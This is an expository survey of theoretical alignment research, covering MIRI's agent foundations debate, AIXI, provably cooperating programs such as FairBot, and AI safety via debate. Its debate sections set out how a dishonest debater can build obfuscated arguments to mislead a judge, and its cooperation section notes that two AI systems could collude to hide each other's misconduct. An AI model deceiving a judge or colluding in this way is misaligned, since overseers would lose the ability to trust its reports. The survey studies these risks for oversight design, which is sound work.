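Soares does not expect anyone to run the unbounded programs. Deep Blue never searched the full game tree, but its designers needed the idea of one. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, yet engineers use probability theory in many systems that handle uncertainty. Soares also cites Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out what computers could do before anyone had built a modern one. These examples show that such concepts can carry over to practical systems, but not how often they do, because people tend to forget the theories that came to nothing.

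The best-known criticism is Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). Dewey led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had given MIRI a grant. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for its attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making from first principles. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, and that it would be very worrying to build advanced AI without some description of what it was doing, but he doubted that MIRI's research would supply one.

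One of his reasons was that ideal methods would probably need too much computation to run, so engineers would have to approximate them, and the approximations might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Chess shows that this depends on the approximation. Alpha-beta pruning provably finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find. But a program that stops searching after a few moves and counts pieces can misjudge a position. If it stops just after its queen captures a pawn, it will count a pawn gained, even if the opponent can take the queen on the next turn. The resulting play is not "almost perfect", and Shannon's guarantee does not limit how bad it can be. Dewey acknowledged that he had not gathered evidence on how often approximations would fail in this way.

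He also could not find any case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, though two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work. He suspected that the concepts would not suit this purpose. For example, researchers might be able to describe an input-predicting neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, without learning anything about how the network could fail.

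Dewey thought there was about a 25 percent chance that MIRI's research would apply to advanced AI. He gave it about a 20 percent chance of helping significantly if it reached maturity and researchers did little other work on alignment. Taking other research into account reduced this to about 10 percent. He thought it about 75 percent likely that other approaches were more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, because few others would support it and he thought a 10 percent chance was worth something.

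Part of his evidence was a review that Open Philanthropy had organized the year before, in which seven computer science professors, a graduate student and the organization's technical advisers assessed five of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other technical work, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative". Some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive. The review is evidence of how a small number of experts saw the work, and Dewey gave an example of how such opinions can mislead. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made an important advance in decision theory, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication.

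In a reply below Dewey's essay, Soares agreed that AIXI had had limited influence. He explained that it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible actions, so putting them together added little. He hoped for contributions more like those of Shannon, Turing and Bayes. He compared the mistakes he feared to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. This seemed minor, but decades later it was still a major source of security holes.

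This only partly answers the objection about approximations. If MIRI's product is a set of concepts, engineers do not need to approximate an ideal agent, and there may be no guarantee to lose. But then the research no longer offers a guarantee either, and it is harder to tell whether the work is succeeding.

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that people defended the research for four different reasons and often did not say which one they meant.

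| Argument | What the research has to deliver | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some insight that is useful for safety | It might speed up AI capabilities as well |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, without which alignment is hopeless | Other research also clarifies concepts, and imprecise ones may be too far removed from practice |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from scratch | Good reasoning may be too messy for such a theory, or the theory too costly to use |
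| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any AI system will act | The same objections, against a much more demanding goal |

Rice and Manheim interpret Dewey as attacking precise specification, though they say his criticism could also apply to prediction. They quote Soares's reply to him as an example of deconfusion. Dewey and Soares were therefore partly arguing about different claims. An unbounded theory can clear up confusion even if every practical version of it loses its guarantees, but engineers cannot learn from it how to build a system they can trust unless some of those guarantees survive.

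Ngo now favours using an understanding of intelligence to align neural networks that companies will build without that understanding. He thinks both MIRI and its critics overlooked this use of the theory. Researchers would not have to construct an AI from first principles, which now looks unlikely to happen in time. But this use is closer to the prediction argument, because the theory would have to apply to systems whose inner workings nobody designed.

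### Experiments, and AIXI as an upper limit

The dispute continued in 2025, when Alex Altair published *Agent foundations*. Altair does not run experiments because he thinks researchers already have the information they need. They know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but they do not yet understand what follows from it. He argues that existing AI models would not help because they do not yet display the kind of powerful agency he wants to understand. He compares his field to computer science, where Turing's 1936 paper did not depend on experiments and researchers worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

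A reply to the essay objected that experiments are how people find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real. Humans and current AI models are both partly agent-like, and the models are cheap to test. The reply argued that if a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous systems. It also suggested that computation may be an unusually easy concept to formalize. Even for computation, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, is of no practical use if the constants in the formula are enormous.

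Another commenter pointed out that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all began with thought rather than experiment. The critic answered that scientists then tested and corrected such ideas. They disagree about how long a theory can go untested, not about whether it can begin with thought alone. A theory of programs that nobody can run is especially hard to test.

An unbounded theory can be useful even if no one tries to approximate it. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as an upper limit on machine intelligence. Forecasters can extrapolate from today's systems, but superintelligent ones may be very different, so it helps to know what no system could exceed. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. Thermodynamics does imply that any engine working between 900 and 300 kelvin can turn at most two thirds of its heat into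 work, although no real engine reaches that limit.

AIXI's limit is less informative than an engine's. It holds only on average, so a specialized program can still outperform AIXI at a particular task. An engineer can calculate how far an engine falls short of its limit, but nobody can calculate exactly how far an AI system falls short of AIXI, because AIXI is uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that a significant gap remains between the theory and today's practice.

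They also argue that training a large network to predict text can count as a limited approximation of ideal prediction, one that improves with scale. Dewey thought a very similar description might be possible but unhelpful. They say their arguments give current methods some theoretical support but are neither complete nor conclusive, and they do not think the theory was the main driver of modern AI. So far, the theory has mostly helped to interpret successful systems after other people built them.

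### AI provers and the excuse that the mathematics is too hard

Theorists have less excuse than they did a year ago for keeping an unrealistic assumption only because the mathematics is too hard without it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results from an internal model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model had worked on about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63 percent of those 372, though the company soon withdrew three of the proofs. Forty-two percent had a complete proof in Lean. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution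 of prime numbers, and wrote the proof in Lean.

These systems also change one of Soares's reasons for choosing problems. He wanted people to solve certain problems themselves because relying on an unreliable reasoner to design reliable ones is risky. Lean checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

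There is much less evidence of AI systems helping to make alignment models more realistic. The problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) come from established fields such as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory and group theory. In a discussion that began in March, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reported that when they and a colleague were working, the colleague tried to hand work to language models at least once a day on average. The models were good at finding known facts and could occasionally combine a few into a technically dense but conceptually simple proof. For anything novel they were "almost always useless". When someone asked about newer models, the answer was that it was too early to tell, although they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

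Most theorems treat an agent as a single decision-maker that pursues the same goal throughout. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026) relaxes this assumption by modeling an agent that can end up in conflict with its own future selves. It shows how the agent can get stuck with a poor outcome even if it discounts the future consistently. The model is still simple. Its author developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance".

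AI agents from the startup Resolution translated the resolution of singularities, a theorem known since 1964, into Lean. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the alignment theory group Timaeus launched the startup in June under the name Sequent. Timaeus works on singular learning theory, which drops a standard assumption in statistics, that different settings of a model's parameters always give different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption. For instance, if a network multiplies two of its parameters, setting them to 2 and 3 has the same effect as setting them to 1 and 6. Singular learning theory depends on the resolution of singularities, so the agents formalized a tool for a more realistic theory of learning. They did not extend that theory, because the theorem was already known.

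*VALG* (2026), a paper about an AI system for research in machine learning theory, identifies a likely reason for the slow progress. Automated provers generally take the formal statement as given and do not assess whether a revised version would still answer the researchers' original question. That assessment is most of the work in relaxing an assumption. Formalization can at least show which assumptions a result relies on. The paper describes a project in which AI helped translate parts of machine learning theory into Lean, which exposed implicit assumptions and missing steps in the standard presentations.

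Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is optimistic that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could also automate safety research. A commenter replied that this depends on whether alignment has a lasting solution, which it may not. Even if it does, a prover needs a precise statement to work on. The off-switch theorem already has one, so researchers can ask a model to retry the proof assuming a less rational human. They cannot do the same for the diamond program until someone defines what it means for a model of the world to contain carbon.

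## Limited proof length: cooperation between programs that read each other

Results that assume unlimited computing power sometimes hold without that assumption. In 2014, researchers proved that two programs that read each other's source code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, but each program had to search an infinite list of possible proofs. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, later proved the same for programs that consider only proofs up to a fixed length, provided the limit is large enough.

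Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, which a logic journal published in 2019, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's score first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always raises a player's score by 1 point and lowers the other player's by 2, so with no later rounds and no reputation at stake, standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

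Now suppose the players submit programs instead of choosing moves, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that two economists had already found a cooperative pair in the 1980s.

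In that pair, each program cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Critch calls this program IsMeBot. Two copies earn 2 points each. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent defects and that player earns at most 1.

Cooperating only with exact copies is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect even though the program still does the same thing. If two teams write the same rule, one in Python and the other in C++, their programs also defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Adding a list of approved opponents helps only with the programs on the list. If the programs instead simulate each other, the simulation never ends unless a random step interrupts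 it.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about both.

If everything the axioms prove is true, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and no such proof exists for an opponent that defects.

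The outcome is harder to predict when two FairBots meet. Mutual cooperation looks consistent because each could have a proof that the other cooperates, but so does mutual defection, because then there would be no proof to find. The answer follows from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb.

Write S for a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, ⊢ for "proves", and □φ for the statement "S has a proof of φ". Löb's theorem is:

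If S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

In words, if a system can prove "if φ is provable in this system, then φ is true", then it can prove φ. This is surprising because □φ → φ seems to express only trust in the system's own proofs. For example, a system that could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable in this system, then 0 = 1" would, by Löb's theorem, also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove even this much about its own reliability, which is Kurt Gödel's result that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

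For the two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Suppose there is a proof of "A and B". Then there are proofs of A and of B, so the first program finds the proof of B and cooperates, and the second finds the proof of A and cooperates. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem it also proves "A and B", so both programs cooperate.

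The argument does not require the two programs to have the same code. They can be written in different languages and, under certain conditions, use different formal systems.

No one could run this version of FairBot, because no general procedure can establish that a proof does not exist. Barasz and colleagues worked with it because proofs about programs with proof-length limits are untidy. They expected all their theorems to hold for such programs "with the right parameters".

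### Why most people expect defection

Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots with a very large proof limit would do. At first everyone, including Critch himself, either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation, such as that the programs would cooperate because cooperating is better for them. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports a similar result from talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 percent predicted defection.

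People usually reason that two FairBots cannot prove mutual cooperation, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A proof would apparently have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on forever, which no finite proof could do.

But a proof can avoid this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If there is a proof of this sentence, both programs will cooperate." Suppose there is a proof of Ψ. The system can check that proof and therefore prove that it exists. Combined with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs will cooperate. The FairBots find this proof and cooperate. So if there is a proof of Ψ, both programs will cooperate. This is what Ψ states, so the reasoning is itself a proof of Ψ, and the programs cooperate.

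The same logic can produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program called CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection". Two CUPODs with large proof-length limits defect against each other, because for them the self-fulfilling prediction is defection. CUPOD seems kinder than FairBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt, and it never exploits them. But the outcome depends on which action requires a proof, and this makes CUPOD the worse design.

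### A limit on proof length

Critch's bounded FairBot looks for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects if it finds none. The length limit ensures that it always finishes. If k is too small, FairBot defects even against a program that always cooperates, because the shortest proof of that cooperation is longer than k characters.

Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters". Each step of the argument about Ψ makes the proof longer, so Critch had to show that the finished proof still fits within the limit. The result is the parametric bounded Löb theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let f(k) be a proof length that depends on k. If f grows fast enough, then there is a threshold k̂ such that:

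If S ⊢ for all k, (□ with limit f(k) of p(k)) → p(k), then S ⊢ for all k > k̂, p(k).

The condition on f is f(k) ≻ 𝓔(O(log k)). The logarithm appears because a proof about a FairBot with limit k has to include k, which takes about log k digits to write. The function 𝓔 bounds how much longer a proof becomes when the system also has to prove that the proof is valid. Critch expects this growth to be roughly proportional in practical systems, in which case f only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of log k.

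For two FairBots, f(k) is k, which easily meets the condition. Suppose the general argument, covering every k above the threshold, takes a million characters. By Critch's estimate, the proof of cooperation for one particular k then takes about two million characters, plus the digits of k. Raising the limit k from 10 million to 10 billion lets the programs consider proofs a thousand times longer, but adds ten binary digits to the proof of cooperation.

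Critch extended the result to a wider class of agents. An agent A with limit k is G-fair if the system can prove that A cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a short enough proof:

S ⊢ (□ with limit k + G(ℓ) of "the opponent cooperates with A") → "A cooperates with the opponent"

Here ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and G(ℓ) is an extra allowance for longer opponents. For any two G-fair agents there is a threshold r such that they cooperate whenever both their limits are above r.

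The agents need the allowance because their limits can be very different. An agent with a limit of a thousand characters could not write down an opponent's limit if that number had a million digits. Critch requires G(ℓ) to be greater than 6f(2^ℓ), where f again outgrows 𝓔(O(log k)) but grows more slowly than k. If checking a proof lengthens it only proportionally, f(k) = (log₂ k)² is suitable. The allowance must then exceed 6ℓ², or 6 million characters for an opponent whose code is 1,000 characters long.

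FairBot therefore cannot be exploited at any proof-length limit, since that depends only on the proof system being reliable, but two FairBots are guaranteed to cooperate only when the limit is above a threshold. If the designers set the limit too low, the two FairBots earn 1 point each, the same as players who never saw each other's code.

### Searches that have to fail

The expectation that every theorem would carry over to limited proof length has been harder to confirm. FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it earns 2 points when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They proved that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators.

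To approve FairBot, PrudentBot needs a proof that FairBot's search for a proof would fail. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that the search fails would also show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, explain why such cases are difficult. Proving that a statement has no proof of at most k characters may itself take more than k characters. In their example, a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect, and cooperates if it finds one. If the search succeeded, the proved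 statement would be false, so the search fails and the program defects. Any proof that it defects must therefore be longer than k characters, because the program would have found a shorter one.

This leaves some matches undecided. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. It cooperates with FairBot, but only because its search for a proof that FairBot is CUPOD finds nothing. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that this search fails. Whether that proof fits within the limit depends on an open question about the lengths of consistency proofs. If it doesn't fit, FairBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

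Oesterheld proved that FairBot, PrudentBot and two other programs from the literature can cooperate with one another, while the copy-only program cooperates with none of them. This is good evidence that cooperation does not depend on one particular design. But Oesterheld mostly ignored limits on proof length for simplicity, and noted that they matter more for PrudentBot.

Duclaux and colleagues settled what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns either program into the other. In the proof system Duclaux and colleagues built, this exchange also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. No program can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates at every limit on proof length.

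They checked this work in about 159,000 lines of Lean, mostly written by AI agents. They also corrected an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy". The example is a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. It defects against an unconditional cooperator, although Critch and colleagues had answered that it would cooperate. A proof that the program defects would also prove the implication, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic, so defection is again self-fulfilling.

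### The cost of a guarantee for large limits

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but does not give its size. Even if the necessary proof is fairly short, finding it may be impossible in practice. The programs that Critch and colleagues define search for it by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10⁴⁰ possible 20-character strings. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 300 trillion years to check them all.

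However, the theorem does not depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Practical versions would need a search flexible enough for unfamiliar opponents but much faster than trying every possible proof. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs' search finite but computationally impractical, and they proved how the programs would behave without running them.

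Critch also kept the assumption that each program can read the other's true source code. Duclaux and colleagues relaxed it by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A version of FairBot that cooperates when programs that provably cooperate have enough of the probability can be exploited, because the actual opponent may not be one of them.

They also proved that partial information about the opponent's program can be useless. If both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only stable outcomes in which each player submits a single program are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. For example, a player who sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs cannot reward or punish what it does on any others.

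FairBot can read its opponent's code, but if that code is too tangled to analyse, FairBot defects even against an opponent that would have cooperated. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which arbitrary programs received each other's source code. Analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Finding a short proof about a large neural network would probably be even harder.

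Cooperation between programs is also not always good for people. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation may mean that both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues study these games partly to understand such collusion. The theorem therefore gives designers of AI oversight a reason to worry about collusion, though its conditions are reassuringly hard to meet.

### Language models that read each other's strategies

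Language models can read code without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well models could predict from a program's code whether it would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. On 239 human-written programs, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with the programs' names hidden and 84 percent with nearly every name in the code scrambled.

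The model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten rounds, after which the model could inspect the opponent's program and write a new one. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they moved towards simple rules like tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's previous move.

In a repeated game, players can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. FairBot plays only one round, so its cooperation needs a different explanation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used no formal verification. Their results show that models can often predict what a program will do, which would be useful for cooperation like FairBot's, but they do not test Critch's theorem.

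Glass's 2026 experiment comes closer to the circular situation of two FairBots. Its nine strategies are short documents in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, reads the other's document and either splits a sum of money equally or keeps it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. Mirror, which shares if and only if the other player would share with it, had the highest total score. The strategy that always shares and the one that always takes came last.

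When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, and the judge chose sharing. Two other models each agreed with at least 78 of the judge's 81 decisions across all the pairings. Glass calls the choice of sharing "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". A more suspicious judge could have chosen taking without misapplying the rule. FairBot's code leaves no such choice, because it requires a proof before cooperating and Löb's theorem supplies one. The experiment therefore resembles the theorem but does not test it.

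The theorem is already proved, but experiments could usefully test whether its conditions can be met in practice. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two FairBots would finish running and cooperate on an ordinary computer. They proposed testing this by building FairBot in a proof assistant, with a proof search guided by rules of thumb. They also asked how different the two programs could be and still cooperate.

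## Limited computation: debate between AI systems, and proofs that alignment is undecidable

Critch's theorem about FairBot still held when each program could consider only proofs up to a fixed length. Two other well-known results also assume unlimited computing power, one encouraging for alignment and the other discouraging. The first is a theorem that a judge with modest computing power can settle extremely hard questions by listening to a debate between two AI systems with unlimited computing power. The second is a proof that no program can always tell whether another program will harm people, which assumes that the programs being checked have unlimited computing power.

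### Debate with unlimited debaters

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge directly. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the system that gave the most useful true information, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

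In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters expect to decide the matter, rather than everything that could be said about either place. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

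Their theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It states that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is such a judge that reaches the right answer if both debaters play optimally. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. One example is working out who wins a board game of limited length if both sides play perfectly. Without debaters, a polynomial-time judge could solve only problems that are quick to compute. With one adviser and no opponent, it could also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check.

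Counting prime numbers shows how debate goes further. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, Bob points to the second half, which contains only 11 and 13. Alice splits that half and says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob points to the second group. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that a single number such as 15 is prime, and the judge can check that.

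Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about all numbers of up to 200 binary digits takes 200 rounds. The judge adds a few numbers and tests one of them. But Bob needs the true counts to know which half contains the lie, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10³⁰ steps to compute them. The judge's task is easy because the debaters have done a calculation that no real machine could finish. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as "analogies only" and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

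### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several dishonest tactics. In one, a debater made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning was convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that does not know how the debate continued. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also extends the 2018 theorem to a larger class of problems.

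They had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number, and no known algorithm can do that in a reasonable time. Splitting the range further does not help, because the one small part that the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

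The judge cannot always side with the debater who suspects a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can claim to suspect one in a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the factoring example would fool anyone, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They could not find a similar difference in the physics debates.

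They also give a recipe for these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the claim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand, but neither side knows which ones are false.

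If the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions that this debater could have supported with a complete, checkable argument. This excludes much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be 90 percent confident in an answer, with good reason, without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

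They expected an argument to remain trustworthy if it was small enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it contained many flaws. Each of the two main repairs relies on one of these kinds of argument.

### A complete argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires a complete argument. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If Alice drafts a long contract and gives a million-step argument that every clause is correct, the person still checks only one step.

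A false conclusion requires at least one false step, and Bob can find it by redoing the steps. For a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

The theorem replaces the assumption that debaters have unlimited computation with the assumption that a complete argument of polynomial length exists and that a person could check each step. It also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

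Another version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and leaves out a study because of a serious flaw. She must state what fraction of people would agree, say three quarters. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with it. The theorem then also requires that a small change in the probabilities of people's answers change the probability of the final conclusion by at most K times as much.

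The number of human judgements depends on K but not on the length of the argument, so the paper calls it constant when K is constant. It can still be large, since with K equal to 1 the protocol as written needs about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. A version of the proof in Lean uses different constants, but both versions guarantee only that the number does not grow with the task.

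Writing out a complete argument can also take a lot of work. A programming assistant would have to document how and why every piece of its code works before anyone criticized it. Some AI systems may also reach correct answers through calculations that have no justification of reasonable length that a human could check.

### Probabilities instead of objections

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) return to debates that examine only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

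Suppose Alice falsely says that a number has no factors, and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor, though neither debater knows which. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is too low by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten again, he is off by about 1 point. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

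An honest Alice can do better because, if Bob gives a low probability to a true claim, his estimates must eventually contradict each other or the human judgement in the last round. Rewards grow each round so that her gain from this contradiction outweighs whatever she lost earlier.

This works only if Bob cannot hide a large error by splitting it into small errors across many subclaims. The theorem therefore requires stability, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number.

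If 80 out of 120 studies found a drug effective, the claim that most of them did fails when 20 of the 80 are overturned and count on the other side. Choosing those 20 at random gives each favourable study a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the claim certainly fails, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 120 steps fails if one step is wrong. Choosing that step at random gives each step a 1 in 120 chance of being wrong, and the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 120.

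Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If claims were split into ten subclaims at each of five levels, a debater who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With ρ equal to 4, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal.

An honest prover needs a stable way to split the problem into subclaims and must know their answers. The estimator does not need stability against a dishonest prover. If the only known argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for every debate.

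The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover. One factor in the bound is 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but it constructs one from the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

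An early version of the paper defined the stability condition in a way that made the main theorem's proof fail. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors, and the July 2026 revision has the corrected definition.

### Less reading, and no second debater

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little the judge has to read. In one example, the debate is about a calculation by a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three of the values, which comes to 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates. Ordinary computers can evaluate a circuit of that size, so neither debater needs unlimited computing power here. The paper's main theorem, that a judge who reads this little can settle the problems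 in PSPACE, again assumes debaters with such power.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. They want a judge to be able to check a single system. Computer scientists have known since about 1990 how to do this for any problem in PSPACE, but the method needs a precise mathematical description of the whole calculation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-system method works for every calculation that consults a source without such a description. If the result depends on every answer from the source, the judge has to check them all.

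Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. This lets the judge rely on spot checks. For example, if the result can tolerate errors in 1 percent of the judgements and more than 1 percent are false, 500 random checks will miss every false judgement less than 1 percent of the time. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the AI cannot change its claims after it learns which judgements the judge will check. Limited computing power helps the judge here, because their most efficient protocols are secure only against a dishonest AI with that limit.

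| Result | Computing power | What the argument must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate theorem | Unlimited for both debaters | No condition, if both play optimally |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Polynomial for the honest debater, unlimited for the dishonest one | Complete, with steps that people can check |
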